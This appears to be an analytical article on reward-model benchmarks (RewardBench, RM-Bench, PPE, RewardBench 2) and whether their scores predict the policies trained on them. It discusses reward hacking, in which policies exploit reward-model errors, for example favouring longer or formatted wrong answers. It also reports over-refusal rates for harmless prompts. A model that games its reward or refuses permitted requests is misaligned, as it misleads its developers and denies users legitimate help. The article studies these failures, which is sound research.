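| Balanced | tulu-2-dpo-70b | 82.0 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 90.4 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
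| Favours refusals | stablelm-2-12b-chat | 93.0 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 78.7 | 56.8 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| Favours refusals | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 90.4 | 41.6 | 76.3 | 71.2 |
| Favours answers | Ziya-LLaMA-7B | 39.0 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 33.8 | 90.4 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| Favours answers | UltraRM-13b | 18.0 | 21.0 | 66.2 | 37.5 | 94.8 | 54.3 | 58.0 |
| Favours answers | zephyr-7b-gemma | 25.0 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 25.7 | 92.4 | 52.9 | 58.2 |

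The published safety scores of tulu-2-dpo-70b and stablelm-2-12b-chat are only 1.3 points apart, but on the 250 pairs with harmless prompts, tulu-2-dpo-70b ranks 24 wrongly and stablelm-2-12b-chat ranks 108 wrongly. Using stablelm-2-12b-chat as the reward would push the policy towards refusing those 108 prompts, because its margins on them are negative. UltraRM-13b would push the policy towards answering dangerous prompts, since it scored the harmful answer higher in 82 of the 100 dangerous pairs. RewardBench reports only accuracy, which does not show how strong either push would be, but developers can calculate the margins from the released individual scores.

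The error in the weights made refusal-heavy models look safer. Each subset should be weighted by its number of pairs, but the leaderboard's code swapped the counts of the two XSTest subsets, giving 250 to the unsafe prompts and 154 to the harmless ones. The paper lists the right counts, but its safety scores match the swapped ones. natolambert corrected the code in September 2024 in *Update src/constants.py* (2024). With the right counts, stablelm-2-12b-chat drops by 4.5 points and zephyr-7b-gemma gains 5.3.

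Even with the correct weights, the safety score favours refusal. A reward model that always scored the refusal higher, whatever the request, would get 66.2%, because refusal is the right answer in 490 of the 740 pairs. One that always scored the compliant answer higher would get 33.8%. With the swapped counts, the first model would have got 79.2%, more than Qwen1.5-14B-Chat. The safety score should therefore be reported with accuracy on harmless prompts.

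### RM-Bench adds writing style

In RewardBench's maths pairs, the better answer is a human-written solution and the worse one comes from a language model. A reward model might tell them apart by style rather than by whether the mathematics is correct, and Lambert and colleagues mention this kind of shortcut as a limitation. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, October 2024) tests style separately. It presents a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, each in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. In the chat domain, the average correct answer has 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 in the Markdown style.

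Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine pairings per prompt, which fall into three levels of difficulty.

| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In Normal pairings, the two answers have the same style and differ only in content. The correct answer is more elaborate than the incorrect one in Easy pairings and less elaborate in Hard pairings. For safety prompts, "correct" means refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one.

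One prompt in the paper is a question about what happened to Schrödinger's cat. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but it still scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. The correct answer's margin is +0.01 against the short wrong answer and −0.18 against the long one. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the correct answer's odds by only 1.1 in the first comparison and divide them by 6 in the second.

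### Below chance in maths and code

The best total in the paper, 70.1%, belonged to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The next table splits its accuracy, in per cent, by domain and difficulty.

| Domain | Prompts | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| Code | 228 | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Maths | 529 | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |
| Safety, should refuse | 284 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 |
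| Safety, should answer | 157 | 96.4 | 93.4 | 89.6 |
| Average | | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |

(The paper lists 129 chat prompts in its dataset statistics but 183 in the text, and its chat accuracies fit 183.)

Liu and colleagues average the two safety categories, then weight the four domains equally. On Hard comparisons, the model scored about 93% in safety and between 28% and 34% in the other three domains. None of these scores is near chance, but they average to 46.6%, close to what guessing would give. In maths, the model scored the more elaborate wrong answer above the correct one in more than 70% of Hard comparisons.

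The model ranked 65.9% of the maths pairs correctly when the styles matched, so it doesn't reward mistakes as such. The drop to 28.4% when style and correctness conflicted suggests that style usually outweighed correctness. A policy trained on these scores could score higher by writing longer, formatted solutions, and would have less incentive to get them right. Liu and colleagues warn that such reward models may misguide a policy in maths and code.

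A reward model can also be weak in only one of maths and code. For example, internlm2-7b-reward reached 67.0% on Hard maths but only 22.8% on Hard code. A combined reasoning score like RewardBench's would be near 45%, which might lead a developer to look for a general weakness in reasoning when the problem is in code.

A reward model can also get a high Hard score by preferring plain, short answers. On maths, tulu-v2.5-13b-nectar-60k-rm got 63.6% of the Hard comparisons right, 47.8% of the Normal ones and 32.1% of the Easy ones. It could not identify the correct solution when the styles matched, as they do in the Normal comparisons, so its Hard result probably comes from scoring less elaborate answers higher. The Normal score is the better guide to whether a reward model recognises correct work, and the gap between the Easy and Hard scores indicates how much style affects its scores and in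 which direction.

Liu and colleagues tested only for length and Markdown biases. In coding tasks, they also noticed that tulu-v2.5-13b-uf-rm strongly favoured bare code over code with an explanation, a bias that the three splits do not measure.

### Opposite safety failures with similar scores

RM-Bench weights the two safety categories equally, which removes RewardBench's built-in advantage for refusals. But a reward model that always favours refusing and one that always favours answering both get 50%, so the average cannot distinguish between them. Two of the models in the paper come close to these extremes.

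On RM-Bench, stablelm-2-12b-chat scored 65.2% for safety and tulu-v2.5-dpo-13b-chatbot-arena-2023 scored 62.3%. The stablelm model got 91.9% on prompts to refuse but 38.5% on prompts to answer, so training on its scores would encourage over-refusal. The tulu model got 34.5% and 90.0%, so training on its scores would encourage compliance with harmful requests. The paper prints 85.86% for the stablelm model's refusals, but its Easy, Normal and Hard results average 91.86%, and only that figure yields the published 65.2%.

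The result for stablelm-2-12b-chat agrees with its score of 56.8% on harmless prompts in RewardBench. The two results are only partly independent, because both benchmarks take those prompts from XSTest, though they pair them with different answers.

Style also affects safety rankings. On prompts that should be refused, tulu-v2.5-13b-preference-mix-rm ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in 93.9% of the Hard comparisons, where the harmful answer was more elaborate. Its accuracy fell to 68.8% when the styles matched and to 32.2% when the refusal was more elaborate. This pattern suggests that the model gives long refusals low scores. The category average, 65.0%, conceals this and would suggest a moderate, more general weakness in recognising what to refuse.

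### Do the scores predict the trained policy?

When Ai2 launched RewardBench, it left the link between a reward model's score and the performance of a policy trained with it for future work. Liu and colleagues examined this link using four existing reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset. The models' developers had used each one to train a policy with PPO, keeping the starting model and settings the same. Liu and colleagues compared the reward models' benchmark accuracy with the policies' results on maths, code and safety tasks.

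The correlation was r = 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and r = 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. Neither is significant at the 5% level. The p-values are consistent with twelve data points, presumably four reward models in each of three domains. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. These intervals overlap too much to show which benchmark predicts better. They also understate the uncertainty, because the three results from each reward model are not independent.

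Liu and colleagues also used Hard accuracy for maths and safety but Normal accuracy for code, arguing that coding answers tend to share one style. This is plausible, but choosing a different measure for each domain makes it easier to find a correlation. Liu and colleagues caution that the correlation may not hold for other starting models or training methods.

A narrower comparison looked at style alone. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat produced policies whose ratings fell less when the evaluation corrected for length and formatting. We would expect this if policies pick up their reward model's stylistic preferences, but the comparison again involves only four reward models.

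### Scores since 2024

The best reward models of 2024 are well behind current ones. Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a compilation of benchmark results, lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M at 97.8% on RewardBench and 96% on RM-Bench. The top models in the original papers scored 89.0% and 70.1% respectively. The RM-Bench total is the average of Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy, so a model with a total of 96% must score at least 88% on Hard, even if its Easy and Normal results are perfect. Developers have therefore shown that the below-chance accuracy of earlier reward models on Hard pairings is avoidable.

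Nathan Lambert, who led the first RewardBench, says in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that the benchmark worked as intended when it came out, but that the models soon changed. Malik and colleagues have since built its successor, RewardBench 2.

A reward model can have a nearly perfect total score and still do poorly on one subset. Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that language models should refuse, makes up 136 of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs. If the total is the plain average of Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning, this subset carries 4.6% of the weight, and a 20-point drop in it lowers the total by only 0.9 points. The older benchmarks are therefore still useful for comparing two versions of a reward model subset by subset. In one later debiasing experiment, the RM-Bench total held steady while accuracy in one safety category fell sharply.

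### ARES: checking a repair subset by subset

In *ARES* (April 2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues used RewardBench this way. They aimed to repair a reward model and a policy that shared safety weaknesses. Because a policy learns whatever its reward model scores highly, they repaired the reward model first and then used it to train the policy.

Liang and colleagues collected pairs in which a 4-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork V2 series had scored a harmful answer too high, and fine-tuned the model on them. They added general helpfulness data to preserve its other abilities, and a dataset called FalseReject to prevent over-refusal. The accuracies before and after fine-tuning are in per cent.

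| RewardBench subset or section | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 99.0 | 100.0 | +1.0 |
| Offensive requests | 99.0 | 100.0 | +1.0 |
| XSTest, unsafe | 95.5 | 100.0 | +4.5 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 78.7 | 94.8 | +16.1 |
| XSTest, harmless | 95.2 | 93.4 | −1.8 |
| Chat | 98.0 | 97.9 | −0.1 |
| Chat Hard | 84.0 | 83.6 | −0.4 |
| Reasoning | 98.3 | 98.2 | −0.1 |
| Total | 94.8 | 95.5 | +0.7 |

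The total rose by less than a point, which largely hides the 16-point improvement on Do-Not-Answer. That subset had been difficult for years. ArmoRM, the 2024 leader, scored 79.4% on it, almost the same as this much newer model before its repair. The safety score also hid the problem because it was already 93.2%. The paper reports a safety score of 97.6% after the repair, which matches an equal weighting of the five subsets. Weighting them by number of pairs, as in the 93.2% figure, would give 96.8%.

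On Do-Not-Answer, the number of correct pairs rose from 107 to about 129 out of 136. Even in the least favourable case, with 29 pairs improving and 7 getting worse, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0003. On harmless prompts, the number of correct pairs fell by four or five out of 250. If five pairs got worse and none improved, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the fall could be chance. It would still be worth testing more harmless prompts before training, because a repair aimed at unsafe answers could easily reduce accuracy on harmless prompts.

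Liang and colleagues then trained the policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had already trained for helpfulness. A language model judged its answers, counting only complete refusals of harmful requests as safe. The share of safe answers rose from 79% to 97% on StrongReject and from 75% to 95% on HarmBench, two tests made up of harmful requests. The policy mostly kept its general abilities. Its accuracy rose from 80% to 82% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and fell from 75% to 73% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

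Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 7% to 10%. The reward model's small loss on harmless prompts would have suggested a rise. This is weak evidence that the loss caused the rise, because the policy also trained on many new harmful prompts, which alone could have made it more cautious.

Some of the safety gain did not depend on the repaired reward model. In a separate experiment, the team trained the policy on 3,000 of the newly collected prompts but kept the original reward model. The share of safe answers reached 94% on StrongReject and 86% on HarmBench, with 9% wrongful refusals. The full method scored 3 percentage points higher on StrongReject and 9 higher on HarmBench. The experiments used different amounts of data, so these differences are only a rough estimate of what the repair contributed.

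Leaving out the FalseReject data had a larger effect on over-refusal. Wrongful refusals rose from 10% to 19%, while the StrongReject score rose to 99%. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have thought this version was better.

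## Preference Proxy Evaluations: the weakest domain as a predictor of the trained model

Liu and colleagues had only four reward models to test whether benchmark scores predict training results. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (October 2024), Frick, Li and colleagues used nine, and had members of the public judge the language models trained with them. They introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and reported that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the trained model's quality better than its scores in its strongest ones.

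PPE has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The second contains 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (Python programming) and IFEval (precise instructions). Each prompt comes with 32 responses from one language model. Accuracy on the first part measures agreement with voters, and accuracy on the second measures how often a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one.

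### Training nine models with DPO

Frick and colleagues started every training run from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and 500 each from MMLU-Pro and MATH, and had the model write 16 answers to each. Each of the nine reward models scored all the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They used the same random ranks for all nine reward models, so the datasets differed only in how the reward models ordered the answers.

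They trained on these pairs with DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues had introduced in 2023. DPO follows from the formula for the best policy, p₁(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log( p₁(y) / p₀(y) ) + β · log Z.

A policy therefore implies a reward for every answer. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels Z and leaves

loss = −log σ( β · log[ p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ] − β · log[ p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ] ).

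At the start p equals p₀, so every pair has a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If the reward model has ordered a pair wrongly, training makes the worse answer more likely relative to the better one. The reward model's scores do not appear in the loss, so a pair with a margin of 0.01 counts as much as one with a margin of 10. The experiment therefore tests the reward models' rankings but not the size of their margins.

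### How voters ranked the results

The team put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models. Users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing. The Arena Scores come from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes. The last column below gives each reward model's accuracy on the PPE votes, excluding ties.

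| Reward model | Arena Score of the trained model | 95% interval | Accuracy on PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6% |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4% |
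| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6% |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3% |

Four of the reward models produced policies that scored below the starting model. The gaps of two to six points are well within the uncertainty, so it is safer to say that these runs made no improvement than that they did harm. The best run gained 38 points, which on the Arena scale means winning about 55% of comparisons with the starting model. It came within 12 points of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. Correcting the scores for length and formatting left the order almost unchanged, and the same four policies stayed below the starting model.

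Neither a reward model's size nor its reputation predicted the trained model's performance well. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, finished last, and the Skywork model that had led RM-Bench brought no improvement. Among these nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena Scores. However, the team had picked popular models that did well on RewardBench, so the scores covered a narrow range, which can easily distort a correlation.

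A reward model can also be accurate in aggregate and still train a language model badly. The PPE votes compare answers from 20 language models, so a reward model's scores also rank those models. Skywork-Gemma's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking, the highest of the nine reward models, but its accuracy on individual pairs was the lowest. Errors on single answers cancel out in a language model's average over hundreds of answers, but not in the same way in training, where the model learns from each pair separately. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on individual pairs predicted the Arena Scores best, while agreement with the voters' ranking had almost no predictive value.

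### The quantile analysis

Frick and colleagues compared weak and strong categories in three steps, using six groups of PPE votes: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, maths, and pairs with similar answers.

1. Standardise each category by subtracting the models' mean accuracy and dividing by the standard deviation. Without this step, a category that is hard for every reward model would nearly always be the minimum.
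2. Reduce each reward model's six standardised scores to one by taking a quantile. Quantile 0 is the lowest score, 0.5 the median and 1 the highest.
3. Calculate the correlation between these single scores and the Arena Scores, then repeat for other quantiles.

In coding, for example, the nine reward models average 61.5% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so Nemotron's 57.9% becomes a score of −1.15. Applying the first two steps to the nine models' published accuracies gives these scores.

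| Reward model | Arena Score | Lowest category | Average | Highest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | +1.69 (coding) | +1.86 | +2.21 (maths) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | +0.46 (maths) | +1.03 | +1.22 (similar answers) |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | −0.11 (instructions) | +0.18 | +0.63 (coding) |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | −0.91 (easy) | −0.67 | −0.55 (coding) |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | −0.61 (maths) | −0.29 | −0.10 (hard) |
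| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | −0.20 (maths) | +0.14 | +0.75 (similar answers) |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | −1.99 (instructions) | −1.70 | −1.53 (similar answers) |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | −0.51 (similar answers) | −0.02 | +0.40 (maths) |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | −1.15 (coding) | −0.55 | +0.08 (maths) |

OffsetBias and Nemotron show how the choice of quantile matters. Nemotron has the better average because its maths and instruction-following scores make up for its poor coding score. OffsetBias has the higher lowest-category score, and the policy trained with it was better by 28 points.

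For accuracy, the team's correlation peaked at 0.80 at a low quantile. The recalculated figures follow the same pattern. From the lowest category to the highest, the correlations are 0.76, 0.79, 0.74, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.61, and using the plain average of the six categories gives 0.71. Lower quantiles also did better for nearly all the other measures the team tried, but these all use the same nine reward models and votes, so they add little independent support.

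Frick and colleagues suggest that a reward model must perform well on every kind of input, since "any domain weakness in a reward model can be exploited by the LLM". *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary of the study, connects this to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers.

The Arena Scores don't test this explanation directly, because each is a single figure for all kinds of prompt. If exploitation were the cause, a policy trained with Nemotron should have become worse at coding in particular. A policy might also learn less about coding from a reward model that labels coding pairs badly, without exploiting it. Or coding might be the most informative category. Accuracy on coding votes alone has a correlation of 0.79 with the Arena Scores, as high as any of the recalculated quantiles.

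### How much nine reward models can show

With nine data points, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.96. This interval is optimistic because 0.80 is the highest value from a search over several quantiles and measures.

The case for a worst-domain score depends on the difference between a correlation of 0.76 for the lowest category and 0.71 for the average. The two scores rank the reward models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99 between them, partly because the categories overlap. A difficult programming question, for example, can count as both hard and coding. Williams's test, which compares two correlations measured on the same items, gives a p-value of about 0.26 for the lowest category against the average and about 0.03 for the lowest against the highest. The data therefore offer some evidence that weak categories are more informative than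 strong ones, but not that they are more informative than the average.

Much of the correlation also comes from the two Athene models, which lead on both the benchmark and the Arena. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.42 for the lowest category and 0.28 for the average, and with seven models neither is distinguishable from zero. Four people worked on both the study and Athene. Voters did not see the models' names, so this overlap could not have swayed them, but a replication with other leading models would be more convincing.

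The result also depends on the choice of categories. The quantile analysis leaves out a further PPE group, the pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter answer. InternLM2-7B ranked only 45.8% of these pairs correctly, the lowest of the nine reward models, yet it trained the third-best policy. Adding this group as a seventh category would cut the correlation for the lowest category from 0.76 to about 0.31, but the correlation for the average only from 0.71 to about 0.65. There is a good reason to exclude the group, because selecting pairs by their outcome penalises any reward model that shares the voters' usual preference for longer answers. But a developer who relies on a worst-domain score has to make many such decisions, and this one determines whether the lowest category predicts better than the average.

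Sampling error makes it uncertain which category is weakest. The maths group has 2,564 votes, so each maths accuracy is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, and by more once ties are left out. InternLM2-7B's accuracies in maths, instruction following and easy prompts are within 0.3 points of each other, so which one comes out lowest is nearly a matter of chance.

### A failure in code that voters did not punish

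The five tests with checkable answers give the opposite result. With the same procedure, the lowest test score correlates at only 0.30 with the Arena Scores, compared with 0.55 for the average. Without standardising, the correlations are 0.17 and 0.60.

The two InternLM2 models account for much of this. The policy trained with InternLM2-7B scored 1204 and the one trained with InternLM2-20B scored 1173, even though the 20B model had the better worst-domain score. On MBPP-Plus, InternLM2-7B preferred the working program only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while InternLM2-20B did so 58% of the time. The 20B model was also at least as accurate as the 7B model on general knowledge and science.

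Length probably explains part of InternLM2-7B's failure. A baseline that favours longer answers gets 31% on MBPP-Plus, so the longer program in these pairs is usually the broken one. The same baseline agrees with 59.8% of the PPE votes. A bias towards longer answers can therefore lower a reward model's score on code tests while raising its agreement with voters. InternLM2-7B was third of the nine on coding votes, at 63.5%.

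An Arena user who reads a program without running it may well miss a bug, so the policy trained with InternLM2-7B could have become worse at writing working code without losing many votes. The Arena result is a counterexample to the idea that any weak domain lowers users' overall ratings, but it doesn't show that training on the reward model left coding ability intact. A developer who needs correct programs should test the trained policy on programming tasks.

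One PPE result suggests that such weaknesses can be exploited. Frick and colleagues used the reward models for best-of-N selection, raising N from 1 to 32 answers. With more answers, a correct one is more likely to be available, but so is one that exploits an error in the reward model. On MBPP-Plus, many reward models picked worse programs as N grew. Across all five tests, with answers from Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B's picks were correct 56.5% of the time at its best N and 46.2% of the time at N = 32. InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell only from 58.6% to 57.0%.

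### Offline training and missing safety prompts

DPO may also have given the policies few opportunities to exploit a weak domain. The study ran DPO offline, on a fixed set of answers that the starting model had written before training. PPO is online, so the policy keeps generating new answers during training. If it finds a kind of bad answer that the reward model overrates, it can then produce more of them. A weak domain could therefore do more harm with PPO than it did in this study. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may involve more over-optimisation or may need different qualities in a reward model, and they limit their conclusions to their own base model and algorithm.

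The study also did not test safety. The team used OpenAI's moderation tool to remove potentially harmful conversations from the PPE votes, and removed unsafe prompts from the training data. None of the six categories measures whether a reward model prefers a refusal over dangerous instructions, or a helpful answer over a needless refusal. A reward model could have got every such pair wrong without affecting its PPE accuracy. Extending the worst-domain result to safety is a reasonable precaution, but these data provide no evidence for it.

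### Later tests with online training

No later study appears to have repeated the quantile analysis, with either DPO or PPO. Several have tested whether total scores predict the results of online training, and the scores were mostly poor predictors. In PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, the three reward models with the highest PPE correctness scores produced some of the weakest policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks for personalised answers with PPO results and found rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.37.

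In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the PPE votes themselves to test generative reward models, which write out a comparison of two answers before naming the better one. Two of the models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, matched 65.2% and 65.1% of the votes. Lai and colleagues then used each to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the average score on these tests collapsed for the policy trained with RRM-32B.

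The team then had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reward models' written reasons with reference explanations. When RRM-32B picked the right answer, its reasons failed to match in 62.4% of cases, against 36.9% for Qwen3-14B. For example, it might prefer a sympathetic reply because of its bullet points. Across the reward models in the study, accuracy on the PPE votes correlated only at 0.22 with the trained policies' average results. Counting a verdict as correct only if the reasons also matched raised the correlation to 0.96. RRM-32B is much of the reason the first correlation is so low, because the six other policies with published results give about 0.65. A reward model can evidently have a serious weakness spread across all categories, which looking for the lowest-scoring category might miss.

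The same experiments show why the trained policy's scores should also be broken down by domain. Training with one of the reward models, an 8-billion-parameter model that the team had trained on verdicts alone, raised the policy's average score from 53.9 to 57.6. But its score on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, fell from 67.6 to 58.3.

*RLAR* (2026) reports a more extreme imbalance from training on several domains at once. Training with general-purpose reward models cut accuracy on GSM8K by as much as 49 points, while some of the same reward models improved results on LeetCode programming problems and on another maths test. This fits the idea that training can exploit a reward model's weakness in a narrow area. It also suggests that "maths" may be too broad a category for finding such a weakness, since a gain on one maths test can offset a large drop on another.

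## RewardBench 2: which domain scores predicted the trained model

Frick and colleagues trained their policies offline and had voters judge them. Ai2 tested online training when it released RewardBench 2 in June 2025, in work that Malik and colleagues published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They used PPO to train policies with 17 reward models and measured the policies on standard language-model tests. A reward model's benchmark score had almost no bearing on the policy's average result unless the score was very low. Whether the reward model and the policy shared a starting model and training prompts mattered much more.

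### One correct answer among four

About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from real users, whereas earlier benchmarks often took their prompts from the same tests that developers later use to judge policies. The benchmark has six domains, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

| Domain | Prompts | Correct answer | Incorrect answers |
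|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors, often subtle ones |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a checkable rule, such as ending every sentence with an emoji | Break the rule |
| Maths | 183 | Right | Wrong |
| Safety | 450 | Declines the request, fully or in part | Comply |
| Focus | 495 | Addresses the question | Address a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several equally good answers | Wrong |

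In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one correct and three incorrect answers, so accuracy looks lower than it would on pairs. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers are normally distributed with equal spread, a reward model that ranks 62% of pairs correctly will pick the right answer out of four 37.5% of the time.

### How Ties scores margins

Ties is the only domain in which the size of a margin affects the score. The score depends on whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

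For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model might give 2.0 to red, 1.8 to green, 1.5 to violet and 0.5 to brown. The lowest-scoring correct answer is 1.0 above brown, and the correct answers differ by at most 0.5, so the model meets both conditions. If red scored 4.0 instead, the ranking would still be right, but the correct answers would differ by up to 2.5 and the model would fail the second condition.

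Such a preference would affect training. With β = 0.5, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of "red" over "violet" by exp(5), about 148, but the odds of "violet" over "brown" by only exp(2), about 7.4. The policy would therefore learn to favor "red" over "violet" much more strongly than it learned to avoid "brown". The Ties condition also works on any score scale, because it compares two gaps within the same model.

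### Two models with the same average

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Skywork model have nearly identical averages in Malik and colleagues' tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a general language model that the team prompted to judge the answers, while the Skywork model is a dedicated reward model.

| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
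| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 76.7 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 96.9 | 91.7 | 81.8 | 75.3 |

On precise instructions, Claude got the equivalent of 87 of the 160 prompts right, and Skywork got 60. Even in the least favourable case, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for this gap. On the 450 safety prompts, Skywork made about 14 errors and Claude about 44, though the provider's safety filters may have blocked some of Claude's judgements.

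The near-tie also depends on including all six domains. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain because it doesn't fit a format with one right answer. Without Ties, Claude would average 77.0 and Skywork 74.0. Averages from different papers are therefore comparable only if they cover the same domains.

All 25 models in the paper's main list score lowest on precise instructions, so a worst-domain score would first need the standardising step that Frick and colleagues used.

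The best of these 25 models averaged 77.2, and a later version of the paper has a top score of 84.1.

### Best-of-N results followed the benchmark

Malik and colleagues first used reward models to select answers, without training a language model on their scores. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 language model that had not yet had preference training, generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The tests were GSM8K and MATH (maths), HumanEval+ (programming), IFEval (instructions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), PopQA (factual questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (general requests, judged by a language model).

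A reward model's average score on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers it selected. Of the domain scores, factuality correlated most strongly with the overall result. The maths score predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, which RewardBench 2 attributes to the lack of a downstream test for those skills.

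The 0.87 correlation was measured under favourable conditions. Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a weak model to write the answers. Stronger models got more of their 16 answers right, so it mattered less which one the reward model picked. The reward models also had a wide range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation, and many shared a base model or training data.

### PPO results did not

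The PPO runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used β = 0.05. Each policy's score is an average over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 average | Best-of-16 average | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3, prompts matched to the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
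| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The benchmark did identify harmful reward models. Training on the reward model that scored 6.1, far below chance, cut the policy's result from 54.1 to 38.0, while training on one that scored 22.1, about chance, left it almost unchanged at 54.2. Both results fit the formula for the optimal policy.

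Above that level, the score was little help in predicting the trained policy's results. In the first row of the table, the benchmark averages span almost 19 points, while the policies' results span only 1.2. The correlation between them is −0.26, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5.

Adding the five mismatched reward models makes the benchmark average misleading about PPO. Across the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, the average correlates at 0.65 with the best-of-N results but at −0.72 with the PPO results. The highest-scoring reward model, at 72.6, produced the worst of the 14 policies, only 0.4 points above the starting model. It was also the best of the 14 reward models at selecting answers, so a best-of-N trial would not have exposed the problem.

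A domain-by-domain check would probably not have caught the mismatch between reward model and policy. The best reward model that the RewardBench 2 team built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct equals or beats the best one it built on Tulu 3 8B SFT in every domain except safety, where it is 0.2 points behind. The problem comes from how the reward model and policy are paired, which can't be seen by testing the reward model alone. The mismatch can also be slight, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 share the same pretrained base model and differ only in their later training.

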